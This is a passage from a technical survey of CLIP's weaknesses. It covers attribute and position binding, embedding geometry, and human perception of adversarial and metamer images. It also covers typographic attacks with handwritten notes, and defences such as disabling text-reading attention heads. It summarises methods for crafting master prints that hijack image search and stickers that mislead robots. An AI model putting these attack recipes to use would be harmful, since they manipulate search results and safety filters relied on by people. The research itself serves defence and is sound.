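They trained only the matrix, using captions with swapped colours as wrong answers. Accuracy on the cubes, spheres and cylinders rose from 58% to 95%. But adding a matrix made CLIP worse at ordinary labelling. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56% to 46% with a matrix trained on COCO captions, and to 51% with one trained on a larger set of web captions.

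A linear classifier can read the pairing from the embedding, but as with JPEG settings, CLIP may not use it to choose a label. The classifier's accuracy on new cases also depends on its training examples. In another test, training left out certain pairings, such as a brown cube. The matrix got 1.3% of the test scenes right, and a fully fine-tuned CLIP got 0.3%.

The evidence for positions is weaker than for colours. Training the matrix on colours left CLIP's accuracy at 31% on a version of What'sUp with four possible positions, where guessing gets 25%. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained the matrix on half of the benchmark and tested it on the other half, accuracy rose to 54%, so the single embedding does retain some information about position. But both halves contain the same kind of photograph, so the matrix may have learned something that works only for those scenes.

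### What a similarity of 0.99 means

Half the squared distance between two embeddings is one minus their similarity, so at a similarity of 0.99 the embeddings of the paired photographs are 0.14 apart, an angle of about eight degrees. Whether this difference is enough to separate two captions depends on its direction. Suppose the "left" and "right" captions have a similarity of 0.98, which puts them 0.2 apart. If the image difference pointed the same way as the caption difference, moving the object would change the margin between the captions by 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.028. Multiplied by a logit scale of 100, that is 2.8, enough to take the probability of "left" from 80% to 20%. But if the image difference pointed in a random direction in CLIP's 768 dimensions, the scaled margin would typically change by only 0.1. Even a small general bias toward one caption would then outweigh the change, and CLIP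 would choose that caption for both photographs.

A comparison of CLIP with LLaVA found signs of such a preference on MMVP. By the usual rule, CLIP got 14% of the pairs right. Under a looser rule, CLIP passed a pair if the first photograph leaned more towards the first caption than the second photograph did, even if both favoured the same one. It passed 64% of the 150 pairs, where guessing would pass 50%. That is 21 pairs above chance, more than three standard deviations, so the small differences between the embeddings tend to be in the right direction.

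The numbers also need a baseline. CLIP's image embeddings occupy only part of the available space. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* examines them before CLIP rescales them to length one, and describes images and texts as forming two separate ellipsoids, neither centred on the origin. Being off-centre gives all image embeddings a component in common, which raises the similarity even of unrelated pictures. If unrelated pictures have an average similarity of b, removing the common component changes a similarity of s to roughly

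$$s'=\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

With b at 0.5, a similarity of 0.95 becomes 0.90 and one of 0.99 becomes 0.98. With b at 0.8, the same two similarities become 0.75 and 0.95. Crowding can therefore make 0.95 much less remarkable, but two photographs at 0.99 are close for either value of b.

The paired photographs in What'sUp arguably should have similar embeddings, since they show the same objects in the same setting and a person would also rate their overall similarity high. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) uses image pairs that differ in a detail needed to answer a question. Their average CLIP similarity is 0.95, and people could reliably detect the differences. Two images can have a high similarity and still differ visibly when most of the picture stays the same. A high similarity is more surprising for CLIP-blind pairs that look different as a whole.

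### Can image-to-image similarities be trusted at all?

Some researchers doubt that CLIP's similarities between images mean much, because its training compares images only with texts. Two photographs can be equally close to the word "cat" and still be either near each other or far apart, so training seems to leave their distance to chance. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that every image is compared with many texts. If the rows of a matrix T are d text embeddings in a d-dimensional space, and S holds their similarities to all the images, then the image embeddings are the columns of

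$$X=T^{-1}S$$

and $X^{\top}X$ gives every similarity between images.

The reply works if T has an inverse, which requires the texts to point in d independent directions. It isn't enough for them all to be different, as Herzog and Wang suggest, since three different vectors can lie in one plane. Even then, the argument shows only that the similarities to texts determine the similarities between images. If the texts barely distinguish left from right, images that differ only in this way can still be very close together. Training also doesn't prescribe exact similarities to texts, because it only rewards the model for scoring the right text above the others.

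Their experiments are more persuasive. On an easy collection of cats and dogs, CLIP's average precision was 99.3% with text queries and 87.1% with image queries. Encoders trained on images alone scored lower with image queries, 81.8% for DINOv2 and 84.3% for DINOv3, which suggests that the gap isn't due to a fault in CLIP's image similarities. A photograph of a cat on a sofa may reasonably resemble one of a dog on a sofa, and an image query doesn't specify whether the animal or the sofa matters.

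Herzog and Wang also improved image searches by keeping only the directions in which the names of ImageNet's classes vary most. This raised the average precision of CLIP's ViT-L/14 from 53.7% to 61.3% over 13 datasets. SigLIP 2, whose training also compares images with images, gained about as much. But the method lowered CLIP's precision by 2.3 points in searches for driving photographs with the same weather, and by 1.0 point in searches for the same time of day, because those details lie partly in the directions it removes.

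Some encoders are still better than CLIP at finding pictures of the same kind of thing. Without that step, DINOv3 averaged 70.8% on the same 13 datasets and SigLIP 2 58.6%. But the original SigLIP, which learned only from images paired with text, reached 57.2%, so SigLIP 2's extra comparison of images with images seems to have added little. Herzog and Wang say their experiments don't strictly disprove the misalignment hypothesis, and none of them test left and right.

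### Can one score meet every demand?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that better training can't solve these problems, because no arrangement of single vectors compared by cosine similarity can. They assume perfect encoders, which can place any image or text anywhere on the unit sphere, and a simplified world of clearly distinct objects. Their first requirement is that an image be closest to the names of the objects it shows. The other three are that the space distinguish which object has which attribute, where objects are, and whether a caption describes something as absent. They claim that a space that meets the first requirement can't meet any of the others.

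The proof starts with an image of two objects, x and y. It should be close to the images of each object alone and far from those of all other objects. Maximising the first two similarities minus all the rest gives the normalised sum

$$i(x,y)=\frac{i(x)+i(y)}{\lVert i(x)+i(y)\rVert}$$

where i stands for an image embedding. (The step assumes that the embeddings of all the objects roughly cancel when added up.) Next, they assume that giving an object a colour moves its embedding slightly towards the word for the colour, so that a red car becomes

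$$i(\text{car}_{\text{red}})=(1-\delta)\,i(\text{car})+p\,t(\text{red})$$

where t is a text embedding, δ is small, and p depends only on how close the object is to the colour word. Cars and balls are about equally likely to be red or black, so p is the same for both objects, and black has its own factor q. A scene with a red car and a black ball then points in the direction of

$$(1-\delta)\big(i(\text{car})+i(\text{ball})\big)+p\,t(\text{red})+q\,t(\text{black})$$

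and so does a scene with a black car and a red ball. The two embeddings are identical, and nothing computed from them can tell the scenes apart.

The proof's weak step is going from a demand to an optimum. The first demand is only that the image must be closer to "car" than to "boat", and so on. A finite list of such strict inequalities still holds after a small enough movement, so one could shift the embeddings of the two scenes slightly in opposite directions, making them different without violating the first demand. The proof shows that the optimal arrangement loses the pairing of colours and objects, not that every arrangement must. Kang and colleagues test the effect of random noise and find that the two scenes still have a similarity of about 1, which still allows a usable difference, as the probes show on real CLIP embeddings.

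Their proof for positions has a similar gap. It uses an image whose objects have the same locations as in a second image and the same relation as in a third, so the part of its embedding that encodes layout should resemble both. But the proof makes the second and third exact opposites, because it assumes that each image is pushed away from false captions as strongly as it is pulled towards true ones. A weaker push would not make them opposites. For negation, the argument is that "not a cat" ends up directly opposite "a cat", which puts "not a cat" and "not a dog" too far apart, although both are true of most other things.

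Kang and colleagues conclude that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings can't help, but Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix did help with colours. To test their conclusion, Kang's team trained a small network on computer-generated scenes, giving it CLIP's image and text embeddings together. It scored 25.4% on What'sUp, no better than guessing. The matrix that reached 54% had been trained on photographs from What'sUp itself. Both results make sense if the single embedding holds some information about position in a form that is hard to extract when the pictures are unfamiliar.

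### Scoring the patches instead

Kang and colleagues propose a replacement that keeps CLIP's frozen encoders but doesn't reduce each image and each caption to a single vector. For each image and caption, it computes the cosine similarity of every text token with every patch token and with the global token, giving a 30 by 197 table. A small convolutional network then turns the table into one score. Words such as "left of" match no particular patch, so the method replaces their rows with fixed random patterns that the network learns to recognise. Kang and colleagues trained one version on generated scenes and another on COCO photographs, each with about 20,000 examples.

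| Test | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Trained on generated scenes | Trained on COCO | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, four positions | 30.5% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 25% |
| Positions in COCO photographs | 48.9% | 65.6% | 72.4% | 50% |
| Colours of simple shapes | 20.2% | 31.0% | 39.9% | 25% |
| Negation in COCO captions | 41.5% | 38.8% | 48.6% | 25% |
| Caltech101, ordinary labelling | 82.6% | 77.8% | 79.2% | 1% |
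| Flowers102, ordinary labelling | 67.7% | 52.9% | 43.7% | 1% |

The gains on positions are consistent with the LLaVA experiments, since the new information again comes from patch tokens that CLIP doesn't use in its label. The fixed patterns account for part of the gains, but without them the version trained on generated scenes still scored 48.6% on What'sUp, well above CLIP. Replacing the convolutional network with a small transformer lowered the score to 29.4%, so the patch tokens help little without a suitable network to read them.

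The method loses some accuracy in naming flowers and much of CLIP's convenience. A search system can store one CLIP embedding per photograph and compare it with any new text by a single dot product. With this method, it would have to store 197 vectors per photograph and run the network again for every caption.

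## What human observers see in images made to fool models

Researchers who attack CLIP seldom show the altered images to human observers. Experiments that do so only partly support the assumption that people see no difference. People rarely choose the label an attack targets, but they notice some of the larger changes, and changing pixel values by two levels out of 255 slightly biases their choices. When a search builds an image from noise to produce a chosen model output, people usually can't recognise anything in it.

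### One image for many captions

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single images that match many captions better, by CLIP's measure, than real pictures of the things described. The name echoes "deep master prints", synthetic fingerprints that match large numbers of real ones. For captions $c_1,\dots,c_n$, the search minimises

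$$L(x)=-\min_{k}\, s(x,c_k)$$

where s is the cosine similarity between image and caption. Each step improves whichever caption currently scores lowest, so the search can't succeed by matching a few captions very well and neglecting the others.

The team ran this search in three ways. One starts from random pixels and changes them by gradient descent for 1,000 steps. Another starts from an existing picture and can change each pixel value by up to 15 levels. The third works without access to CLIP's weights. An evolutionary algorithm generates about 31 candidates at a time, part of the image generator Stable Diffusion turns them into pictures, and CLIP's scores guide the next round. In 18,000 rounds, CLIP scores more than half a million pictures.

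Freiberger and colleagues used the titles and artists of ten famous paintings as captions, with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 for 336-pixel images.

| Image | Similarity to the ten captions |
|---|---|
| The painting that matches the caption | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Random noise, before any search | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Master print from random pixels | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Master print from an existing picture | 0.45 to 0.49 |
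| Master print from the evolutionary search | 0.32 to 0.38 |

They then targeted 25 ImageNet classes with the version of ViT-L/14 that takes smaller images. The master print that started from random pixels scored higher than all but one of the 1,250 validation photographs in those classes (50 per class), or 99.92% of them. It also scored higher than an average of 87% of the photographs in the 975 classes they had not targeted.

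Master prints mainly threaten image search. Someone who adds one to a collection could make it the top result for many queries, and Freiberger and colleagues suggest that people might do this to bury certain pictures or advertise a product. A master print's zero-shot label means little, because the image is almost equally similar to all the target captions.

### Why real pictures are easy to beat

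CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions. Because of this "modality gap", even a well-matched picture and caption have a similarity of only about 0.3. Freiberger and colleagues argue that the gap allows images unlike any photograph to score higher.

A short calculation shows how much room there is. If n captions all have a similarity of b to one another, the direction of their sum has a similarity to each of them of

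$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\,b}{n}}$$

A single vector can have a cosine similarity of 0.32 with each of ten completely unrelated captions (b = 0), which is higher than eight of the ten paintings scored. If the similarity between captions is b = 0.5, an assumed value, this rises to 0.74. It is therefore not surprising that a vector can score higher than every painting, but it is surprising that an image can have an embedding close to such a vector, as the search showed by reaching 0.54.

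The proposed repair moves the two regions closer together. With Δ as the average image embedding minus the average text embedding, it replaces each image embedding v and text embedding t by

$$v'=v-\lambda\Delta,\qquad t'=t+\lambda\Delta$$

Freiberger and colleagues set λ to 0.25, which halves the distance between the averages while preserving most of CLIP's accuracy. The master print that had beaten 99.92% of photographs now beat 3.2%, but it had been optimised for the old embeddings. When the team searched again on the repaired model, the new master prints beat 39% to 63% of the photographs, depending on the search method.

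They also trained a separate network to detect master prints made from existing pictures, and it was right 99.01% of the time. Its training and test images came from the same search procedure, so this result is little evidence that it would detect master prints designed to evade it.

It is less certain how strange these images look to people. Freiberger and colleagues call the image made from random pixels unrecognisable. The one made from an existing picture still clearly resembles a natural image but has some unnatural patterns, and they invite readers to judge how obvious those patterns are. The search worked poorly when it could change pixel values by at most ten levels.

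### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) measured what people recognise in "model metamers", images that produce nearly the same response inside a network as a given photograph. The term comes from research on human perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people can't tell apart.

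To make a metamer, the researchers record the network's activations A for a photograph at a chosen stage of processing. They then start from random noise, whose activations are A′, and change its pixels by gradient descent for 24,000 steps to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

This resembles embedding matching, but it can target any stage of the network, and it starts from noise instead of another photograph. If the result looks like a cat, that must be because of what the network responds to. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than two random images' activations match each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label.

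In the human test, participants saw a metamer or an ordinary photograph for 0.3 seconds, then a noise pattern for 0.3 seconds. They then chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, clock or truck, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The stimuli came from 400 photographs, and about 20 people took part in each experiment. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people named 89% of ordinary photographs correctly.

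In most of the networks, metamers from the early stages closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them. People's recognition fell at later stages and came close to chance at the last ones in all ten standard networks, although the networks still recognised the metamers as well as they recognised photographs. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. Two of the ten networks that Feather and colleagues tested were CLIP encoders, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32, so training on captions did not make the late metamers recognisable to people.

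Noise that CLIP matches to a photograph of a cat doesn't look like a cat to people, so CLIP must be insensitive to some differences that determine what people see.

Most of these differences seem specific to each network. Metamers generated from one network's late layers were usually unrecognisable to other networks, and those that other networks tended to misclassify were also hard for people to recognise.

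But the search method affects what metamers look like. Gradient descent changes only what the network responds to, so much of the original noise remains. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search without gradients. For standard networks, other networks recognised its images from late stages much more easily than they recognised metamers. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-stage metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but reports natural-looking ones when the search matches several networks together. A noise-like metamer shows that a network confuses some noise with a photograph, but not that every image that produces the same response looks like noise.

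Feather and colleagues compared networks with and without adversarial training, and in every case people found the adversarially trained network's metamers easier to recognise. Training on random noise did not have this effect. People still recognised metamers from the late stages of adversarially trained networks less well than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

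Fine-tuned CLIP encoders seem to improve in the same way. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) altered a grey image so that its embedding matched a photograph's. The result looked like noise with ordinary CLIP, but showed the right subject with an encoder fine-tuned by FARE, which trains CLIP to keep its original embeddings under attack. These are only printed examples, though, and the researchers did not test whether people could recognise the subjects.

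### Small changes sway people a little

An attack on a photograph leaves most of the picture intact, so people can still name the subject. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked whether the added pattern still pushes people towards the class the attack targets. They computed the patterns using a group of image classifiers, not CLIP.

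In the first experiment, 38 people briefly saw images with changes of up to 32 levels and chose between the true class and the target class. Their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) than when the researchers added the same pattern upside down. Such large changes may simply have hidden useful parts of the picture.

Three more experiments, with almost 400 people each, used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels and had no time limit. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a named class. The last column gives the bias in the direction of the attack across all four budgets.

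| What the two copies were | Bias above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| One pushed towards its true class, the other away from it | 3 to 5 points |
| One pushed towards a wrong class, the other with the same pattern mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| Each pushed towards a different wrong class | 5 to 7 points |

In the last of these designs, people's answers changed with the class named in the question. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that they merely chose the more distorted copy, because they would then have chosen the same copy for every class.

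Even at a budget of two levels, people in that design chose the copy that the attack favoured on 52% of trials. A neural network that played no part in making the images chose it on 85.3%. If observers either pick up the signal or guess, these rates imply that the signal determined about 4% of people's choices and about 71% of the network's.

This finding contradicts the strict claim that such small changes have no effect on human perception. It doesn't show that people consciously notice the changes, and they mostly still give the images the same labels. When participants classified single altered images, they made few errors even with changes of 16 levels.

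In another comparison, people saw two versions of a photograph, one altered to fool a convolutional network and the other to fool a network built on self-attention. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 16 levels. People judged the self-attention version more like the target class 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Its patterns followed edges in the picture more closely. The result is relevant to versions of CLIP that use Vision Transformers, which are also built on self-attention.

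Earlier studies disagreed about whether what people see in adversarial images matches the labels machines give them. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people can anticipate those labels for a wide range of images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses from features such as colour, and found that it fell almost to chance in better-controlled tests. Most of those images were plainly odd, so neither study settles how people respond to faint changes to photographs.

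The network used to compute a change also matters. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that changes computed on adversarially trained networks moved people's answers towards chosen categories, while changes computed on an ordinary network had no targeted effect. The changes were large, some with an L2 norm of 30. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image with values from 0 to 1, that would change each value by about 20 out of 255 levels. Asking people to name a category is a less sensitive test than asking them to compare two copies, which may be why this study found no effect from an ordinary network.

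### Can people spot the alteration?

Most tests of CLIP use budgets between 1 and 4 levels, and some attacks on commercial models use 16. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how often people notice altered images at such budgets. People almost always missed the smallest changes but detected those of 4 and 8 levels at a "semi-consistent rate". These results roughly match what Schlarmann and colleagues had guessed without testing it.

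In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and altered images side by side and rated the difference from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (visible and annoying). The average rating was below 2 for budgets of 1 to 8 levels and above 2.5 for budgets of 16 and 32. Many people may still have seen a difference at the smaller budgets, since a rating of 2 means "visible but not annoying".

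*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) includes the human test most closely related to CLIP. The paper introduces a successor to M-Attack, which uses CLIP-type encoders to mislead commercial models. Participants sorted 50 images, half of them altered, into "perturbed" and "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered images at a perturbation budget of 16 levels and 27.4% at 8.

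These figures are hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Someone who saw no difference but called 42% of all images perturbed would also flag 42% of the perturbed ones. A balanced design that corrects for such habits is more informative. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022) used one to test people on image changes designed to disturb neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. At a strength of 1 on the paper's scale, people were right 51% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

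In a second test of the M-Attack successor, ten people saw 40 images, all altered by up to 16 levels, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from a method called AnyAttack but only about 30% of those from either version of M-Attack. Because everyone had to pick half the images, these percentages rank the methods by visibility but don't measure how often people would notice each method's changes. They do show that changes within the same limit can differ greatly in visibility.

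A pixel budget, the most that any pixel may change, can be a poor guide to whether people will notice an alteration. In *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, the mean SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images, is 0.85 with a budget of 8 levels, 0.63 with 16 and 0.47 with 32. The paper does not call any of these changes imperceptible. The images that Salman and colleagues made by embedding matching scored at least 0.98. Distances computed by a neural network can predict visibility better than a pixel budget. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a distance based on the features of AlexNet, an early image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with how well people could see several kinds of attack.

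### Which of two pictures is more similar?

Croce and colleagues tested whether CLIP agrees with people about which pictures look alike, rather than how to label them. In their main dataset, NIGHTS, each item has a reference picture and two others, and people have judged which of the two is closer to the reference. The pictures are synthetic and vary in properties such as pose, perspective, colour and the number of items. CLIP's answer is the picture whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to the reference's embedding. Random guessing would be right half the time.

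The team compared ordinary CLIP models with versions fine-tuned with FARE or TeCoA. In each cell below, the first figure is agreement with people on unaltered pictures, and the second is agreement after an attack changes the reference picture by up to 4 levels.

| Image encoder | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 81.7% / 0.0% | 87.2% / 65.4% | 89.1% / 74.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | 85.1% / 0.0% | 91.1% / 71.8% | 91.0% / 79.1% |
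| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% / 0.0% | 90.6% / 71.5% | 91.9% / 79.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% / 0.0% | 90.6% / 74.3% | 92.3% / 81.9% |

Adversarial fine-tuning raised agreement with people's similarity judgments by 3 to 7 points on unaltered pictures. On BAPPS, a collection of small image patches with various distortions, agreement rose from between 66% and 69% to about 74%. The same fine-tuning usually lowers zero-shot accuracy, so an encoder can match people's similarity judgments more closely while getting worse at naming what an image shows.

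Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses fragile pixel patterns and leaves features closer to what pictures mean. When they trained the encoders directly on people's answers in NIGHTS, the FARE version's advantage nearly vanished, with a score of 95.3% against 94.8% for the ordinary ViT-B/32. Ordinary CLIP can therefore learn to make these judgments without adversarial training, although its similarities reflect them less well before it is trained on people's answers.

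Images in NIGHTS differ in some of the same ways as CLIP-blind pairs, such as viewpoint and number of objects. But the dataset's labels record which picture people judged closer overall, so the gains from fine-tuning don't show that the encoder can tell blind pairs apart.

FARE's protection is useful where people have a motive to fool a similarity search. In one test, a filter classified each image by its most similar labelled example. With ordinary CLIP, the filter caught 91.6% of pornographic images, but only 4.2% after an attack with a budget of 8 levels. With the FARE version, it caught 92.2% before the attack and 75.0% after it.

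Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, used six encoders to alter images so that they became more similar to target texts, then checked whether an independent model found evidence of the target in the results. It found substantially more when the encoder had been adversarially fine-tuned than when it was ordinary CLIP or SigLIP. None of the encoders reached the study's reference level, set by blended images, but the three best came close enough that they may match it. For ordinary CLIP, a larger rise in an image's similarity to the text did not predict more evidence of the target.

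*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) cautions against expecting robust models to classify images as people do. The researchers used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four adversarially trained classifiers labeled differently, one choosing "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels. Each classifier agreed with people on about half of the trials that included it (48.6% to 51.3%).

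The average had to be about 50%, because every human answer matched one classifier's answer and contradicted the other's. The result is still informative because people largely agreed with each other. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time, so the pictures weren't just ambiguous. None of the four classifiers consistently matched the human answers.

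A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no role in creating the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. All of these models were ImageNet classifiers, and nobody has reported the same test for adversarially fine-tuned CLIP.

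## Clear photographs that CLIP names differently from people

CLIP can also mislabel a sharp photograph that nobody has secretly altered. If someone sticks a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to an apple, CLIP may label the photograph "iPod", although people can easily see the apple. Mistakes like this can occur because the image embedding omits something visible or represents it too weakly. The class descriptions may also be badly worded, or the right one may be missing from the list. Testing the same photograph with a different list often helps to tell these causes apart.

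### The apple and the paper label

The apple example comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which studies what the units inside CLIP's image encoder respond to. *Zero-Shot Image Classification with CLIP*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library AutoGluon, repeats the test on OpenAI's two photographs with six class names.

| Class name | Plain apple | Apple with the "iPod" label |
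|---|---|---|
| Granny Smith | 99.85% | 2.4% |
| iPod | 0.13% | 97.6% |
| Library, pizza, toaster and dough together | 0.02% | 0.01% |

The odds went from about 800 to 1 in favour of the apple to 40 to 1 against it. At a logit scale of 100, that takes a change of about 0.10 in the difference between the two cosine similarities:

$$\frac{\ln 795+\ln 40}{100}\approx\frac{6.7+3.7}{100}\approx 0.10$$

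OpenAI attributes the effect to "multimodal neurons", single units of the network that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to pictures of spiders, the word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$", so dollar signs written across a photograph of a dog can make CLIP label it "piggy bank". The researchers call this a typographic attack, and it requires only pen and paper.

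To measure how often a written word changes CLIP's label, Goh and colleagues printed a word eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed 7% to 8% of the pixels. "Trash" turned the label into "waste container" in 95.4% of cases, "shark" into "great white shark" in 62.2%, and "meow" into "Siamese cat" in 46.5%. They had searched for words that worked well, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse. The labels came from linear classifiers that were trained on CLIP's image features and used no class descriptions. The written word therefore changes the image features themselves, so the wording of the classes can't be the whole explanation.

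Conflicting words also affect people, who are slower and make more mistakes when naming the ink colour of the word "green" printed in red. When Goh and colleagues gave CLIP pictures of this kind, it had a very high error rate.

Although "iPod" is the wrong label for the apple, the word does appear in the picture. A caption such as "an apple with a note saying iPod" would be correct, but it isn't among the labels CLIP can choose from. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that linear classifiers could identify the written word from the last layer of CLIP-type encoders with over 99% accuracy. Information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network, while information about the object built up gradually. The encoder can therefore record both the word and the object, even though CLIP gives the image only one label.

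### Handwritten notes in 1,162 photographs

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test on real photographs. Nine people photographed everyday objects next to sticky notes with unrelated English words on them, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The researchers made two more versions of each photograph, one with the writing covered in the colour of the note and one with the same word added digitally. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word, so random guessing would be right half the time.

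| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
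| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Across 99 CLIP-type models, handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points and digital text by 36. Digital text is clearly stronger for these models, although Westerhoff and colleagues consider the two equally effective, so tests that use only digital text overstate the effect of handwritten notes. The task is also hard for the model because it must choose between only two labels, the correct one and the written word. A note reading "taxi" might lower accuracy much less if "taxi" were not among the labels.

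At every size, OpenAI's models did worse than other models of the same size. The training data seem to matter a great deal. Ten ViT-B/16 models trained on different datasets ranged from 68.4% to 91.8% accuracy on the handwritten notes. The model trained on an unfiltered web collection scored 88.7%. Another, trained only on the image-caption pairs from that collection that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored as good matches, reached 71.2%. A plausible reason is that OpenAI's model gives high scores to pictures that contain the words of their own captions, so the filter keeps many of them and the new model also learns to rely on text in images.

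Larger notes caused more errors. Among vision transformers trained on the same data, those with smaller patches tended to be more vulnerable, though the largest model was an exception.

Both LLaVA models in the table use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels as their image encoder. The larger one reaches 84.9%, while CLIP with the same encoder reaches only 33.9%. As in the left/right test, the patch tokens still contain much of the information that CLIP's label doesn't reflect. When Westerhoff and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with a safer one, robustness did not clearly improve and overall performance fell.

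### Stopping CLIP from reading

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) describes an early fix that adds a learned token to each class description and leaves the images unchanged. This raised accuracy on real photographs with misleading words from 46.8% to 64.5%, and lowered it on ordinary images only from 61.6% to 60.9%. Better descriptions can therefore partly make up for the written word's effect on the image embedding.

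Newer methods work on the attention heads, the parts of a vision transformer that pass information between patches and to the global token. Hufe and colleagues added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured the share of each head's attention to the patches that fell on the text. In most heads the text drew no extra attention, but in a few heads in the second half of the network it drew much more. The method goes through the heads in order of this share and sets a head's contribution to the global token to zero if that improves accuracy on images with misleading words. It stops when accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs would fall by one percentage point.

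Switching off at most a tenth of the heads raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs with added words by up to 22 points. On other collections, which included real photographs, accuracy rose by up to 31 points. Accuracy on ordinary images mostly stayed within one point of the original, and the largest loss was 1.7 points, on aircraft models.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues find the heads without any class labels. They first break each head's output into many separate features, then average the CLIP similarities between the images that activate each feature. This average is high for a "Siamese cat" feature, because the images that activate it all look alike, and low for a text feature, whose images may share only a word. A second score measures how strongly patches with text activate the feature. In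 the heads that these scores identify, the method shifts attention from the patches to the global token.

Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 46.9% across five CLIP models and four benchmarks, with at most 1% lost on ordinary images. They also tried a version that interferes only when a head is unusually active. If φ is the size of the head's contribution for the current image, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over images without text, the method suppresses the head when

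$$\frac{\varphi-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta$$

for some threshold θ. An image without writing then usually passes through the original model, which reduces the loss on such images further.

A CLIP model that can't read is worse at tasks that depend on reading text, such as finding a photograph of a particular shop sign. Hufe and colleagues recommend their model for safety-critical uses where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading, and they demonstrate the approach on a model for diagnosing skin lesions. Robots may be another such use. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) uses physical stickers to test typographic attacks on household robots that handle objects.

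### A bar in space

CLIP mislabels some photographs because the class name can also mean something else. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) reports several such cases, found by searching for pictures on which two classifiers disagree. One classifier was a CLIP-type ViT-B/16 that labelled images by comparing them with ImageNet's class names. The other, a ConvNeXt, had learned the same classes from labelled photographs and did not use their names.

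The search began with a picture that Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt "a photograph of" and the class name. It then adjusted the generator's starting noise and its text input to maximise

$$p_{\text{CLIP}}(y\mid x)-p_{\text{ConvNeXt}}(y\mid x)$$

where x is the generated picture and y the class. Because the search never changes pixels directly, the results look like realistic pictures and not like the static that some other searches produce.

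For "wooden spoon", the search produced a spoon lying on a wooden table. For "waffle iron" it produced waffles, and for "steel arch bridge" a stone bridge. For "space bar", the key on a keyboard, it produced the words "space bar" against a background of outer space, which makes this example partly a typographic attack. In each case, the picture matches some or all of the words in the class name but doesn't show the object it refers to. CLIP's difficulty with orange squares and blue triangles is similar, since a caption with the right words can match an image even when it pairs the colors with the wrong shapes.

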